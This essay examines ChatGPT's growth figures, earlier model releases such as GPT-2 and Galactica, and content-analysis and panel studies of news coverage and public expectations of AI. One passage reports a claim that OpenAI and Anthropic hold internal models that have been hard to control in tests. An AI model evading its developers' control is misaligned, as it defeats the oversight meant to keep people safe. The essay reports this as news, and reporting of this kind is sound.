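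The estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly active users came from analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, in a note to clients on 1 February 2023. They based it on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates traffic to websites it does not run. Similarweb calculated that about 13 million different visitors a day had used ChatGPT in January, more than twice December's level. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives a more exact number from the note, 123 million, but calls it both "monthly unique visitors" and "monthly active users".

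Visitor counts differ from counts of active users, the people who used the program. Firms that measure traffic from outside mostly see browsers and devices, so they may count a person with a phone and a laptop as two visitors. They may also count as a visitor someone who opened the site, saw the notice that ChatGPT was at capacity and gave up.

The qualifications disappeared quickly. The Reuters story of 2 February, carried by Inquirer as *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), still called the number an estimate. On the same day, Fortune (2023) wrote that more than 100 million monthly active users "have experimented with" ChatGPT, stating the estimate as fact, although it credited UBS. Similarweb then published its own article, *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, which reported the UBS estimate and mentioned that it rested partly on Similarweb data. A reader who saw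 both might have thought that two firms had counted separately. By November 2023, a timeline in *Inside OpenAI* (Gergely, 2023) simply listed January as the month when ChatGPT "crosses 100M monthly users".

*The New York Times* reported a much lower number in early February 2023. Citing two people with knowledge of the figures, it said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about 5 million visits a day. The Verge later used the 30 million figure too. If those insiders were right, the UBS estimate was about three times too high. But they may have been counting something different from UBS, or using figures that were a few weeks old when ChatGPT was growing very fast. OpenAI did not publish a monthly total for January.

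UBS analysts wrote that in 20 years of following the internet they could not "recall a faster ramp in a consumer internet app". News reports also turned this recollection into a claim that ChatGPT's growth was the fastest in history. Korzekwa found that the mobile game Pokémon GO took 27 days to reach 100 million downloads in 2016, while ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million active users. The comparison is uneven because downloads exceed active users, but the gap is wide enough that the record claim looks false.

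Korzekwa still thought that ChatGPT's growth was exceptional. Pokémon GO had months of publicity before it came out, while a search found no news articles about ChatGPT from before its launch. Promotion by OpenAI and news coverage can't have produced the first few days of growth, because there was hardly any of either. Screenshots that users posted on Twitter are a more likely cause.

Investors had reason to care about the user count, because OpenAI had little else to show them. Documents that Kahn obtained projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022. Kahn reports a projected loss of $544.5 million, but that figure equals the sum of the three listed expense categories, so the loss after revenue should have been nearer $515 million. OpenAI forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024, with ChatGPT attracting customers.

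The free users were also expensive. Altman said that each conversation cost OpenAI "single-digit cents" in computing. If the 13 million daily visitors reported by Similarweb had one conversation each per day, OpenAI would have spent between $4 million and $36 million on computing for them in January, perhaps more than it had earned in all of 2022. Microsoft announced its new investment that month.

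Kahn raises the suspicion that OpenAI, which was in the middle of a funding round, timed the launch to help it raise money. OpenAI says the timing was a coincidence. The staff accounts support OpenAI's explanation, because people planning a show for investors would probably have bought enough servers. The release still helped attract investors. Kahn's sources said that demand far exceeded supply in a sale of shares held by staff and founders.

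### The count since then

OpenAI first publicly claimed 100 million users on 6 November 2023, when Altman said that 100 million people used ChatGPT every week, a stricter measure than the monthly count used earlier. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), the weekly figure was about 400 million in February 2025, and Altman gave it as 800 million later that year. Willison's note on ChatGPT's third birthday mistakenly describes the 800 million as monthly.

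OpenAI's staff greatly underestimated user numbers in 2022, but by 2025 the company was overestimating them. It had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and reached that level about seven months late. On 31 July 2026 it announced that its models reached "more than one billion active users", in a post quoted by CTV News. That sentence doesn't specify whether "active" means weekly or monthly, and it covers OpenAI's models rather than ChatGPT alone. OpenAI also reports more than a billion users on a page about how people in different countries use ChatGPT. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the research firm Sensor Tower estimated ChatGPT's mobile app had a billion monthly users in May, which also became a headline about a record.

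OpenAI's latest figures, from a press briefing on 2 December 2026, are about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, notes that the number of subscribers has roughly doubled since February, but that the February number left out business customers. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report of the same briefing, puts the February numbers at more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. If the new total includes both groups, growth was nearer 70% than 100%.

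About one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users now pays. Some of the rest would presumably pay if they had to, so a paid chatbot would probably have reached more than a twelfth as many people, but surely far fewer than the free one did.

### Other releases of similar systems

Companies released many language and image models before ChatGPT, under very different terms. The table lists the main ones in order of release, with dates from the companies' announcements.

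| System | Date | Who could use it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 14 February 2019; full version 5 November 2019 | Anyone could download a small version; OpenAI kept the full one back | Headlines about a text generator too dangerous to release |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 11 June 2020 | Programmers on a waiting list, until November 2021 | Excitement among programmers and investors |
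| LaMDA (Google) | Shown 18 May 2021 | Google staff; a limited test app from August 2022 | An engineer's claim that it was sentient |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 27 January 2022 | Programmers with an OpenAI account | Little public notice |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | 5 August 2022 | Adults in the US, free, in a chat window | Mockery, then little interest |
| Stable Diffusion (Stability AI) | 22 August 2022 | Anyone, free to download | Wide use, including inside other companies' apps |
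| Galactica (Meta) | 15 November 2022 | Anyone, free, on a website | Meta took the site down two days later |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 30 November 2022 | Anyone with an account, free, in a chat window | A million users in five days |

InstructGPT is the closest match to ChatGPT, since OpenAI tuned both with human feedback. The InstructGPT models of January 2022 came from GPT-3, and OpenAI added versions built on GPT-3.5 that spring, although Heaven describes InstructGPT as a version of GPT-3.5. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, told Heaven that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than what the company already had. Schulman said standard tests showed no substantial difference in raw ability.

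On 28 November 2022, only two days before ChatGPT, OpenAI gave programmers text-davinci-003, a new model in the same family. They liked it, especially for its rhyming poems, but the wider public barely heard of it.

The most obvious difference between the two releases is price, but the gap was small. At the time, OpenAI charged about two cents for 750 words of text, gave new customers some free credit, and had a web page where they could type to the model without writing code. A curious person in most rich countries could therefore have tried nearly the same technology early in 2022 for pennies or for nothing. Few did, because OpenAI offered the service to programmers and, as Heaven points out, never pitched those models to the public. Having to open an account with a software supplier and be charged by usage may put people off more than the small price does. Free public release removed both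 the charge and the impression that the product was for somebody else, and comparing these two releases doesn't show which mattered more.

Besides being free, ChatGPT improved on InstructGPT. Fedus said that adding conversations to the training data had "a big positive impact", which the team had not expected. Schulman said that ChatGPT was better at guessing what users meant, and that people could get what they wanted by going back and forth. Standard tests mark a single answer to a single question, so they miss most of this. Programmers who knew how to word a request could already get good work out of the older models, but ChatGPT let people without that skill do so too, by saying what was wrong with the first answer. For them ChatGPT was a better product, whatever the tests showed, which makes it harder to separate explanations based on quality from those based on access.

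Meta's BlenderBot 3, released in August 2022, also had a free chat window, but it failed. Meta recorded about 70,000 conversations in the first days. Journalists asked the chatbot about Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and published its rude replies. Its underlying model was weaker than GPT-3.5, and it was available only in the US. Both limitations and Meta's reputation probably hurt it.

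Galactica was free and open to everyone, and it came out only two weeks before ChatGPT. It was more a writing tool than a chatbot, and Meta promised on its website that it could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopaedia articles. Scientists soon got it to produce fluent articles on absurd subjects, with references to papers that did not exist. ChatGPT also invented facts and references, which Schulman called its makers' biggest concern before the launch. But OpenAI had disclosed this fault in advance and had not promoted ChatGPT as a tool for scientific work.

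Users' tolerance for mistakes seems to depend on what they came for. Agarwal told Heaven something similar about the search chatbots that Google and Microsoft announced in February 2023, where a single wrong fact became a big issue because people expect a search engine to be right. Modest claims may have protected ChatGPT in its first weeks, when a wave of stories about errors could have sunk it, as one sank Galactica. ChatGPT may also have been much more useful, and people may forgive errors in a tool that helps them with tasks such as writing emails.

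Image generators offer a comparison between similar technologies that differed mainly in access. OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from descriptions, in April 2022 and let people in slowly from a waiting list. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August without a waiting list, and anyone with a decent graphics card could run it at home. Five weeks later OpenAI dropped its waiting list, by which time DALL-E 2 had 1.5 million users by the company's own count. Nobody can count the people who ran Stable Diffusion at home, so we can't say which product reached more people. Stable Diffusion's open release pushed OpenAI to open up DALL-E 2 and, if *Forbes* is right, helped persuade the company to bring back its chatbot.

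Google had tuned LaMDA for conversation but mostly kept it inside the company. In December 2022, managers told staff that a wrong answer would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. They may well have been right, but because Google limited access to LaMDA, the first capable language model most people talked to was OpenAI's.

### Why the comparison can't single out a cause

The releases differed in price, chat format, tuning and timing, and several of these usually changed at once. ChatGPT was the only system in the table that was free to nearly everyone, worked as a conversation, had a strong model behind it and came with modest claims. It was also released last, so its users had already spent a summer looking at computer-generated images. Eight releases are too few to separate the effects of these differences, especially since only one became a mass phenomenon.

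The releases also influenced each other. Galactica's failure made OpenAI's staff nervous, and Stable Diffusion's success encouraged them. More importantly, companies decided who got access based partly on how well they expected a system to behave. If a firm opens the models it trusts and hides the ones that embarrass it, the open ones will look more successful even if openness has no effect. Google's caution over LaMDA is an example.

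Asked in March 2023 what was driving the ChatGPT craze, Leike said "we don't understand". A sudden leap in raw ability is a poor explanation, because the people who built ChatGPT deny that there was one. Free access alone is also a poor explanation, because BlenderBot and Galactica were free too and did not set off a similar craze. Most plausibly, tuning and the chat format made a two-year-old technology usable by people without special skills, and free access then let a very large number of them discover this within days. If either had been missing, expectations in late 2022 might have risen much more slowly.

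No company had a reason to run a proper test of how free release shaped expectations. Such a test would have offered the same chatbot on the same day, free in some countries and by subscription in others, and then asked people in both groups what they expected of AI.

### Raising expectations by holding a model back

Free release lets people judge a system for themselves. A company can also raise expectations by announcing a system and withholding it from the public, as OpenAI did almost four years before ChatGPT, whether or not it intended that effect.

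In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued any text it was given. It published a small version but withheld the full one, saying that people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce abuse and spam in bulk. Newspapers described the model as too dangerous to release. The best-known sample was a news story about unicorns in the Andes that spoke perfect English, which OpenAI disclosed had taken ten tries. Readers could not see the other nine attempts or try the full model themselves.

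Researchers objected at once. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher then at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of hyping the model and spreading fear while preventing others from checking its results. OpenAI replied that the decision was an experiment, that it was not sure the decision was right, and that researchers needed to start discussing what to publish before models became more powerful. It released larger versions in May and August. That August, two graduate students from Brown University released their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 of cloud computing credit. OpenAI released the original full model in November and said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

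It is hard to say whether OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was marketing. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that let it take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, so a reputation for powerful models was useful to the company. But a pure publicity stunt would not have needed nine months of staged releases and reports on misuse. OpenAI may have been worried about misuse and also benefited from the publicity.

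Google's decision to withhold LaMDA from the public raised expectations against the company's wishes. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the model, told *The Washington Post* that it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him. The public could check the claim only against the transcripts Lemoine had chosen to publish. Five months later, people could have long conversations with ChatGPT and see how fluently a chatbot talks about itself and how often it is wrong.

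Withholding a model raises expectations only if the public hears about it through an announcement or a leak. Few people outside the field knew in 2022 that Anthropic had Claude, and DeepMind's decision to hold back its Sparrow chatbot got a line or two in specialist reports. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for several days in November 2023, rumours spread that the company had made a dangerous breakthrough. Such talk is criti-hype, which promotes a company at no cost to it. Tech Policy Press, introducing an interview with Hao, called it "a marketing boost for the company" because it made OpenAI's products seem "both powerful and fearsome".

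*Axios* reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. It also reported that both companies have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to control in tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

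The case for taking warnings at face value is stronger for these models than it was for GPT-2, although it is still reasonable to suspect a stunt, since a frightening secret model helps a company's standing with investors. In 2019 OpenAI had no product to sell, so it lost little by waiting. In 2026 both companies earn their money from releasing models, and every month of delay costs them sales. The account also came from employees talking to a reporter, some of whom wanted training to stop, and a marketing department is unlikely to have arranged that. Anthropic answered that secrecy doesn't make anyone safe, which a company using secrecy as an advertisement would probably not volunteer.

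None of this shows outsiders how capable the unreleased models are. People who doubted the claims about ChatGPT could test them the same afternoon, but with GPT-2 they had to wait nearly nine months, or six if they were willing to use the students' copy.

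## Studies of news coverage before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT with hardly any publicity, so people who did not try it learned about it from other users or from the news. To check whether journalists exaggerated what it could do, researchers use content analysis. They collect a large set of texts, classify them by fixed rules, either by hand or with software, and count the results. Their findings depend heavily on which articles they collect and how they define positive, negative and hyped coverage.

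### AI in the newspapers a year earlier

Coverage of AI was fairly sober before ChatGPT. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied the 208 articles in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* that dealt with AI in the headline or first paragraph from July 2021 to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's launch. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 points, such as whether benefits or costs dominated and whom the journalist quoted, and they mostly agreed when checked on part of the sample.

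Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. The coders also looked for hype rhetoric (extremely positive or grandiose expectations) and disappointment rhetoric (statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises). Most articles contained neither, but disappointment was clearly more common than hype. *The New York Times* looked back at Watson, the IBM system that won a television quiz in 2011, as a lesson in technological hubris. On 29 June 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that researchers said it was time to "reset expectations". These papers were therefore telling readers to expect less of AI shortly before most people's expectations rose sharply.

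The overall lead for benefits comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, which published almost half of the articles. Benefits dominated in 58% of its articles, while in the other two papers combined, costs dominated in 46% and benefits in 34%. Including or excluding a single business paper can therefore reverse a study's conclusion about how "the media" covered AI.

The tone of the articles varied most with whom they quoted. Vicsek and colleagues noted whether each article quoted anyone with a stake in the AI product it discussed, including company staff and university researchers who were building it. Of the 52 articles that quoted only such people, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 46% of the 115 that quoted both people with a stake and people without one, and 12% of the 41 that quoted no one with a stake.

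These figures may suggest that sources with a stake in the story persuade journalists to cover it positively, but the subject of the story could also explain the pattern. A reporter writing about a new translation tool calls the people who built it, while a reporter writing about a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition match calls lawyers and politicians. The two stories would differ in tone whoever the reporters called. Separating the explanations would require comparing articles about the same product that use different sources.

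In 21% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, drawbacks still dominated because the journalist added criticism. The share was 38% in *The New York Times* and 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*. When hype appeared, it usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry.

Vicsek and colleagues call a period a hype phase only if it has both inflated language and a rise in the amount of coverage. The year they studied had little inflated language, and whether coverage had risen depends on the comparison year. The three newspapers published far more about AI that year than in the early 2010s but less than in 2019, when coverage had reached an earlier peak. Coverage fell after 2019 and then rose sharply in 2023. AI coverage has therefore had at least two peaks, unlike Gartner's curve, which has one.

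### The size and timing of the rise

Ryazanov and colleagues report a tenfold rise in attention to AI after ChatGPT's launch, but that figure looks too large. They collected 5,846 articles from the six months on either side of the launch, and their monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold.

Even a sixfold increase may be an overestimate. The researchers found the articles through Google searches, and they mention signs that Google gives more weight to recent pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection date from before ChatGPT. Either Fox News hardly covered AI until then, or the searches missed much of what it had published. Coverage roughly tripled on BuzzFeed and grew about tenfold, from almost nothing, on the five Indian sites. Part of the increase therefore came from outlets that had previously published little about AI.

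The Columbia Journalism Review count covered the first six months of articles about ChatGPT and chatbots, using a database of online news and transcripts of American television. Online coverage only picked up in January and February 2023 and, according to The Decoder, peaked with the Bard and Bing announcements. On television, business channels covered chatbots more than general news channels did, with CNBC covering them most. By then, chatbots were getting about as much attention as Bitcoin had in 2021, when its price hit a record.

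Journalists and academics who spoke to Columbia Journalism Review gave reasons for the heavy coverage of ChatGPT that had little to do with its quality. Technology reporter Paris Martineau pointed to shrinking newsroom budgets and the need for search traffic, which push editors to cover every angle of a popular subject. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, suggested that newsrooms paid so much attention because ChatGPT directly affected journalists' own work.

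Stories about chatbots peaked in February, but stories about AI in general did not. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, collected 671 British headlines that named AI, ChatGPT or a similar system, and found 38 in January, 133 in February and 195 in May, the last month they covered. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* draws on 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages over two years. It describes an early burst of interest in the novelty, followed by steady attention.

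Tens of millions of people had used ChatGPT by the end of January, even on the lowest estimate. News coverage peaked about a week later, some ten weeks after the launch, so the surge of stories in February can't have brought in the first users.

This order of events supports the view that free access started the rise, but the press may have contributed too. News mentions began on launch day, and even a small early article can send readers to a website. Expectations also spread well beyond users. Many people who had heard of ChatGPT by February had probably never used it, so they could base their expectations only on news coverage and their friends' opinions.

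### China, where ChatGPT was not available

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, which makes the country close to a case of news coverage without access. Chinese users still searched for ChatGPT online more than users in any other country, according to *Buzz Across Borders* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2025). The researchers collected a year of posts about ChatGPT on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and separated the 30,061 posts by news organisations from the 226,374 by everyone else. For comparison, they gathered 71,457 English-language news articles and 807,508 Facebook posts from around the world.

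Chinese newsrooms paid little attention to ChatGPT for almost two months after its release. Coverage then surged from 27 January to 9 February 2023, at the same time as the peak elsewhere. The surge began on the last day of the Lunar New Year holiday, which may have made it look more sudden. During those two weeks, the most active news account was Cailian Press, a financial news app, with 80 posts, followed by Sina Tech with 64. No Communist Party newspaper was among the ten most active. The outlets kept mentioning the same companies and people, including Bill Gates, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu.

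To find out what drove the coverage, Chen and colleagues used a Granger test, which checks whether one series of numbers helps to forecast another. Suppose a researcher forecasts tomorrow's number of Chinese news posts from the numbers for the last five days. If adding the number of ordinary Weibo posts from those days improves the forecast by more than chance would explain, Weibo activity "Granger-causes" news coverage. In their data, ordinary Weibo posts improved the forecast most clearly. Facebook posts helped less, and English-language news was borderline, with a p-value of 0.05.

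Despite its name, the test does not establish a cause. If Microsoft makes an announcement, Weibo users may write about it the same evening and editors the next morning. Weibo posts would then predict news coverage even though both were reactions to Microsoft. The result is still consistent with newsrooms following the public's interest at least as much as they created it, and most of that public could not use the product.

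So people in a country can get excited about a product that isn't available there, although in China's case people elsewhere were trying ChatGPT for free and posting its answers online. About four months after the February peak, Chinese coverage of ChatGPT had dropped to a low level, while coverage elsewhere stayed high. Lack of access may explain the drop, since people lose interest in something they can't use. But Chinese companies had also started to launch their own chatbots, and a search for the word "ChatGPT" would miss many stories about those.

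### Whether the tone became more negative

Maya Karanouh's *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* found mostly favourable headlines, while Roe and Perkins found mostly alarming ones. The two studies counted different things in different countries, so their findings may not contradict each other.

| Study | Texts | Period | How the researchers judged tone | Result |
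|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karanouh | 7,989 headlines, mostly from American outlets | 23 November 2022 to 29 March 2023 | Software that scores words | 43% positive, 38% neutral, 19% negative |
| Roe and Perkins | 671 British headlines | January to May 2023 | Reading and sorting into themes | 37% impending danger, 11% failures or misuse, 13% benefits |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles from sites in the US, UK and India | 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023 | Software that labels sentences, with a check by hand | Words of danger in 37.7% of articles before the launch and 44.8% after |

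Karanouh used VADER, a program that adds up scores for the positive and negative words in a short text. It rated "Meet ChatGPT, the artificial intelligence chat bot that could take your job" as positive, probably because it scores "intelligence" as positive and no word in the headline as negative. When Karanouh rated the headlines about jobs by hand, nearly twice as many were negative as VADER had found. VADER may do worst on job headlines, since they can describe a threat to someone's job without using negative words. But if it missed negative headlines at the same rate on every topic, the positive and negative totals would be nearly equal.

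Some of the positive headlines probably weren't journalism. "Post" and "council" each appeared about 200 times in Karanouh's collection, most likely because *Forbes* labels articles by members of its fee-paying business councils "Council Post". "Announces" and "solution", both common in press releases, appeared about as often. "Stock" appeared 396 times and "job" 172 times, which suggests many headlines were written for investors.

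Roe and Perkins read every headline, so they avoided the mistakes that software makes, but they had to judge for themselves what counted as "impending danger". That category, which ranged from job losses to the annihilation of humanity, was similarly common in left-wing and right-wing papers.

Neither collection can show that tone became more negative, because neither has articles from before ChatGPT coded in the same way. The closest baseline Karanouh offers is a study by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of thirty years of *New York Times* articles, which were two to three times as likely to be positive about AI as negative. Karanouh's ratio is 2.3 to 1, so on that rough comparison the tone had not changed.

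Ryazanov and colleagues applied the same method to coverage from before and after ChatGPT. The share of articles with at least one expression of danger rose by seven percentage points. Part of that rise occurred because the later articles mentioned AI a third more often, which gave the software more sentences in which to find a danger word. A fairer measure is the share of all labelled expressions that concerned danger, which rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19%. Expressions of warning tripled.

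More strikingly, sentences about danger presented AI as the threat more often after ChatGPT's release. Two members of the team read 200 of these sentences from each period and noted whether AI was the threat or, for example, a tool against one. One reader found AI to be the threat in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found 31% and 67.5%. Many of the new sentences were about fraud and cheating at school, which a free text generator had made easier. Mentions of vague "AI risks" roughly doubled.

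These studies are compatible if coverage became more negative during the spring. Karanouh's headlines stop a week after the open letter calling for a pause, before the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about AI in May. Roe and Perkins's collection includes May, their busiest month. The shift is only a guess, since Roe and Perkins sorted their themes by newspaper and not by month. Over the two years that *A computational mapping* covers, coverage moved towards cautious optimism.

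The tone of news coverage is a poor guide to how much people expected of AI. A headline that AI will put a quarter of jobs at risk is negative, but it also implies that AI can do a quarter of jobs. An alarming story may therefore affect expectations of what AI can do in much the same way as a glowing one.

### The argument that the hype was manufactured

Bareis closely interpreted a smaller number of texts: 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024, the web pages of six chatbots, and public statements by 17 prominent figures, most of them company heads or investors. Bareis found four motifs in these texts.

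- "Strategic ignorance": companies present a program that predicts text as if it were a source of knowledge. OpenAI's and Meta's pages both invited users to ask anything.
- "The weird and eerie": journalists and users dwell on a chatbot's uncanny behaviour, as in the Bing conversation that *The New York Times* published.
- "The battle": newspapers turn competition between Google, Microsoft and others into an arms race for the public to watch.
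- "Crossing the line of the normal": prominent people describe AI as either the end of humanity or its salvation. The open letter for a pause belongs here, and so does Altman's description of superintelligence as perhaps the most important project in human history.

On this account, the hype came from the companies as well as from newspapers that wanted readers, politicians who repeated the industry's predictions, and an audience that went along with it.

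The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna put the responsibility more firmly on the sellers in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that "AI" is a marketing term for quite different technologies, and that using one name for all of them leads people to credit the others with the successes of one. They also argue that chatbots produce text without understanding, and that people who think otherwise are supplying the meaning themselves. In their view, the confusion helps companies attract investment and gives employers an excuse to cut staff or wages, even if the software does the work badly.

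Bareis's selection of articles makes it hard to tell how common the four motifs were. Searches for "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "chatbot" returned 866 results, which Bareis narrowed to 86 by removing duplicates and irrelevant items and concentrating on articles about what chatbots can do. Bareis does not count how many of the 86 contain each motif, or how many contradict them. A close reading like this can show how the arms-race metaphor works, but not whether it was typical of the newspaper or of the press as a whole. Vicsek and colleagues found that the same newspaper had often disputed what its sources said a year earlier.

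Some of Bareis's own evidence also counts against a coordinated effort. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, objected to the word "race" in an interview, and Bareis concludes that the newspaper used the battle imagery more than the executives did. Bareis also concedes in a footnote that the pages for Google's, IBM's and Mistral's chatbots were sober in design and avoided exaggerated promises. OpenAI's staff underestimated demand for ChatGPT so badly that the servers failed. "Manufactured" describes the staged announcements of February 2023 much better than it describes ChatGPT's launch.

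Another question is whether the claims were false. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI has since moved on to research mathematics. These results weaken Bareis's claim that language models are unsuited to facts and logic because of how they work. Bareis also mentions that scientists accused Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, of hyping AI when she said in May 2025 that it would approach human reasoning the following year. By the end of 2026 her forecast looked more accurate than the criticism, at least for mathematical reasoning.

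Bender's earlier work met a similar difficulty. In 2020 Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. When one of them writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has only seen patterns of words. Bender and Koller tried a question like this on GPT-2 and got useless replies. Current chatbots answer it sensibly. Bender could still say that they do so without understanding, but they no longer fail in the way the story predicted.

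Later improvements in the models don't excuse everything people said in 2022 and 2023. The claim that ChatGPT was already a reliable source of facts was false then. Forecasts are different, and critics sometimes dismissed them as absurd because the product of the time could not yet fulfil them. As the models have improved, Bender and Hanna's argument about money and work has held up better than their argument about understanding, because a company can sell a capable tool dishonestly and an employer can use one to hold down pay.

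### Criti-hype, or warnings that work as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021, and Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (2023) applied the idea to chatbots. The article criticized a "strange synergy" between people who hype AI's abilities and people who spread fear about those abilities. It cited a *Time* cover story about computer scientists trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity.

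Investors and customers can take such a warning as evidence that the program is powerful and ignore the rest. The warning also draws attention away from present problems. None of the companies paused after the open letter called for it, and Bareis argues that the letter crowded out questions about misinformation and about who owns the models and the data.

Some of the people who warned about AI had a commercial interest in it. One headline that Roe and Perkins collected reports that Elon Musk was going to launch "TruthGPT" after warning of annihilation. Another reports that Altman admitted to US senators that AI threatens "significant harm". Newspapers also made alarming comparisons of their own. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, all of which compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change.

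But many who warn of danger have no product to sell. Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the pause letter and a later statement about the risk of extinction, is a university professor. Hinton quit his job at Google and said that doing so let him speak freely. Bareis lists both men alongside the chief executives, but a theory in which people stage promises for gain doesn't fit them well.

The companies' behaviour also fits the theory poorly, since companies that profit from frightening talk would have reason to support the people behind it. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped to draft a Californian bill that would have made developers test their models and accept legal liability. The large technology companies lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The companies may have wanted the publicity without the liability, but then the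 people issuing the warnings were not working on their behalf.

A warning may be correct even if the person giving it has a vested interest. Calling it "criti-hype" assumes that its claims about the systems' power are inflated, so the label can't be used to prove that they are, which requires examining what the systems do.

Only about 1.9% of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence, both before and after the launch, according to Ryazanov and colleagues. Because total coverage grew so much, the number of these articles still rose from 15 to 100, so someone reading the news at random was much more likely to come across the idea. But most of the increase in alarm was about more ordinary things than superintelligence.

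### Why articles can't show what readers believed

All of these studies analyze texts and have no data on who read each article or what readers thought beforehand. Their counts give a headline that millions of people saw the same weight as one that almost nobody clicked on. In April 2023, two months after the peak, about half of American voters said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI programs like ChatGPT, according to a Fox News poll cited by Columbia Journalism Review. Much of the coverage had evidently not reached them, or they had not remembered it.

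Readers who saw the coverage did not necessarily agree with it. Vicsek and colleagues point to earlier research in which audiences rarely adopted a newspaper's framing unchanged, because their education, values and experience of the subject affected how they interpreted it. Free access to ChatGPT made it easy to gain such experience. One reader of the Bing conversation might conclude that chatbots were becoming conscious, while another who had used one might see a faulty product.

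Readers also influence newsrooms. Editors who depend on clicks print more of what people already want to read, so coverage could match opinion even if no article changed anyone's mind. Roe and Perkins suggest comparing their headlines with opinion polls, which would show whether the two moved together. To show that coverage changed expectations, researchers would have to give an article to some people and not to others, then ask both groups what they expect.

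## Surveys and experiments: did news or personal use change what people expected?

Few experiments have tested whether news changes what people expect of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys, and only 12.4%, about 31 studies, on experiments inside a survey. An ordinary survey records what people think on one occasion, so it can't show whether anyone has changed their mind. Newspaper readers or chatbot users may answer differently from other people, but that difference may have existed before they read the news or used a chatbot.

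### A Dutch panel and its newspapers

Researchers can learn more by surveying the same people repeatedly and checking what their newspapers printed between surveys. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues did this in the Netherlands during 2023 for *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025). They looked for a moral panic, a period of intense, hostile public discussion in which people greatly overestimate a threat. Sociologists usually assume that the press helps start such panics, but few have checked whether readers adopt the views they read there.

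The team recruited 2,216 adults from an online panel, balanced by gender, age, education and region. In the first round, they asked how many days a week each person read eight printed newspapers and eleven news sites. They first asked about ChatGPT in January and February 2023. After dropouts and the removal of careless answers, 1,212 people remained in that round and 750 in the last. Everyone said whether they had heard of ChatGPT, and those who had then rated its effect on society on two scales from 1 to 7.

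| Round in 2023 | Respondents | Had heard of ChatGPT | Size of effect (1 = none, 7 = large) | Direction (1 = worse, 7 = better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January/February | 1,212 | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March/April | 1,083 | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July/August | 910 | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September/October | 750 | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

Almost nine in ten respondents had heard of ChatGPT by the autumn. The share among all Dutch adults was probably somewhat lower, because people who join online panels tend to be comfortable with technology and because respondents could learn about ChatGPT from the first questionnaire. The researchers also removed anyone who reported having heard of ChatGPT and later denied it, so reported awareness could not fall for any remaining respondent.

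The expected size of the effect rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) between the first two rounds, then stayed level. People who had only just heard of ChatGPT could hardly explain the rise, because their answers would have had to average about 6.3 out of 7, so those who already knew of it must have come to expect more. Dubèl and colleagues instead report a slight decline over time. Their statistical model predicts each answer partly from the same person's previous one, so the earliest answers it can predict are from March and April, when the average was highest.

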